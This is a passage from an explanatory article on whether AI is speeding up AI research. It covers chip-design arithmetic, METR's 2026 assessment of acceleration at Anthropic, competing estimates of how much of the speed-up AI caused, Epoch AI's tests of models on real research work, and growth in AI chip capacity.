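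But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for acceleration. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Some algorithms also help only in larger models, so small experiments could miss them.

### Halving the design time of a chip

Delays limit the chip loop even if AI can do all the thinking. As an illustration, suppose a chip programme takes 39 months, of which 18 are design and 21 are manufacturing, testing and installation. Faster design shortens only the first 18 months:

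| Time spent on design | Whole programme | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 39 months | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 30 months | 1.3 |
| None | 21 months | 1.9 |

Ten such programmes, one after another, would take 32.5 years with ordinary design and 17.5 years with instant design. That would be a large gain, but once design was instant, a better design program would save no more time.

Companies can release chips more often by starting each one before the previous one is finished, as OpenAI did with its second chip. But engineers then have to design the new chip using older hardware, so the overlap doesn't shorten the loop in which each chip helps design the next.

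AI could also make each new chip a bigger improvement over the last. If each 21-month programme quadrupled performance instead of doubling it, the doubling time would fall from 21 months to 10.5. The loop could therefore accelerate for a while without faster factories. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that the current kind of chip has room for only about a hundredfold improvement, or fewer than seven doublings. A different kind of chip might allow about 20 doublings.

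Similar arithmetic applies to research staff. In an online discussion of a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, one reader supposed that tasks other than coding take half of researchers' time. If each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code. Another participant described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones at about the same rate.

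### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Kwa's organisation, METR, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index, published by Epoch AI, that combines scores on many tests.

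According to METR, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR estimates overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

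Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The public can therefore read that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but can't read METR's reasons. The public measurements also depend partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

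The finding is still worth taking seriously because METR accepted no payment, it could state its main conclusions freely, and its team had not expected a large speed-up.

The finding shows that progress has sped up, but not yet that each round speeds up the next. A single speedup could come from a new training method that developers can introduce only once. Epoch AI had earlier found an acceleration on several measures around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. On another test, which allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, progress did not speed up. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for. To show that the loop is accelerating by itself, METR would have to find that the pace keeps rising over several more periods.

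### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

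1. Models improve through better software and through more computing for training. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Software progress itself depends on researchers' work and on experiments. If the two matter equally, and progress grows with the square root of researchers' work, that work has to speed up by a factor of four to nine.
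3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep up the same pace a few months later, the necessary factor might be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and her result depends on the formula she assumes. In her calculation, a bottleneck limits the benefit, so ten times the labour brings only twice the progress. And because improvements get steadily harder to find, AI has to keep increasing researchers' output just to maintain the pace of progress.

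In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone increases it by only 46%. He puts AI's share of the acceleration below half after allowing for the extra research computing. METR's point about training compute doesn't answer this, because training and research experiments are separate uses of compute.

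*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra labour doubled progress without a matching acceleration in computing. This would rule out the view that a shortage of computing cancels nearly all the benefit of extra researchers. If Tadepalli is right about the research computing, the evidence against that view is weaker.

Davidson still thinks computing could become a serious constraint later. He has raised his estimate of the chance that AI will soon do all AI research by more than his estimate of the chance that progress will then accelerate, which he says "could go either way". Cotra is more alarmed. She writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year.

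### Judgement in real research work

METR's index consists largely of tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing a question, noticing which result matters and deciding when to give up on an idea. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by doing more work with the same computing power and by taking over more of the human tasks. Without the second kind of progress, the first brings less and less benefit, because the remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go.

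METR tested some of these tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

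Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any of the tasks. In research work, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

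The November results are also a reason to be cautious about METR's main measure. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly equal scores on Epoch's index, on which METR based the index it used at Anthropic, but Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch's real work. A model's score on the index can therefore be a poor guide to how much the model would help with research.

Despite these results, AI may be useful for research without close supervision, and its weaknesses may not last. Epoch compares the AI's work with finished work by a skilled employee, and a draft that falls short can still save that employee hours. Earlier, in February 2026, a researcher at Epoch tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. The tests suggest that people still supply much of the judgement, so today's gains come from people and AI working together. The r model describes a later stage,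 in which AI does all the research.

### Growth in chip capacity

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

Growth is still very fast, but it has slowed in the period when AI began to help design chips. The figure covers both better chips and larger numbers of them, so a strong feedback loop in either should eventually raise it. The slowdown doesn't show that AI's help has been worthless, since growth might have slowed more without it. The 2023 figure also came from a smaller industry in a sudden boom, when companies could multiply their orders more easily. A future rise in the growth rate would not prove that the chip loops had started, because customers could cause it by spending more.
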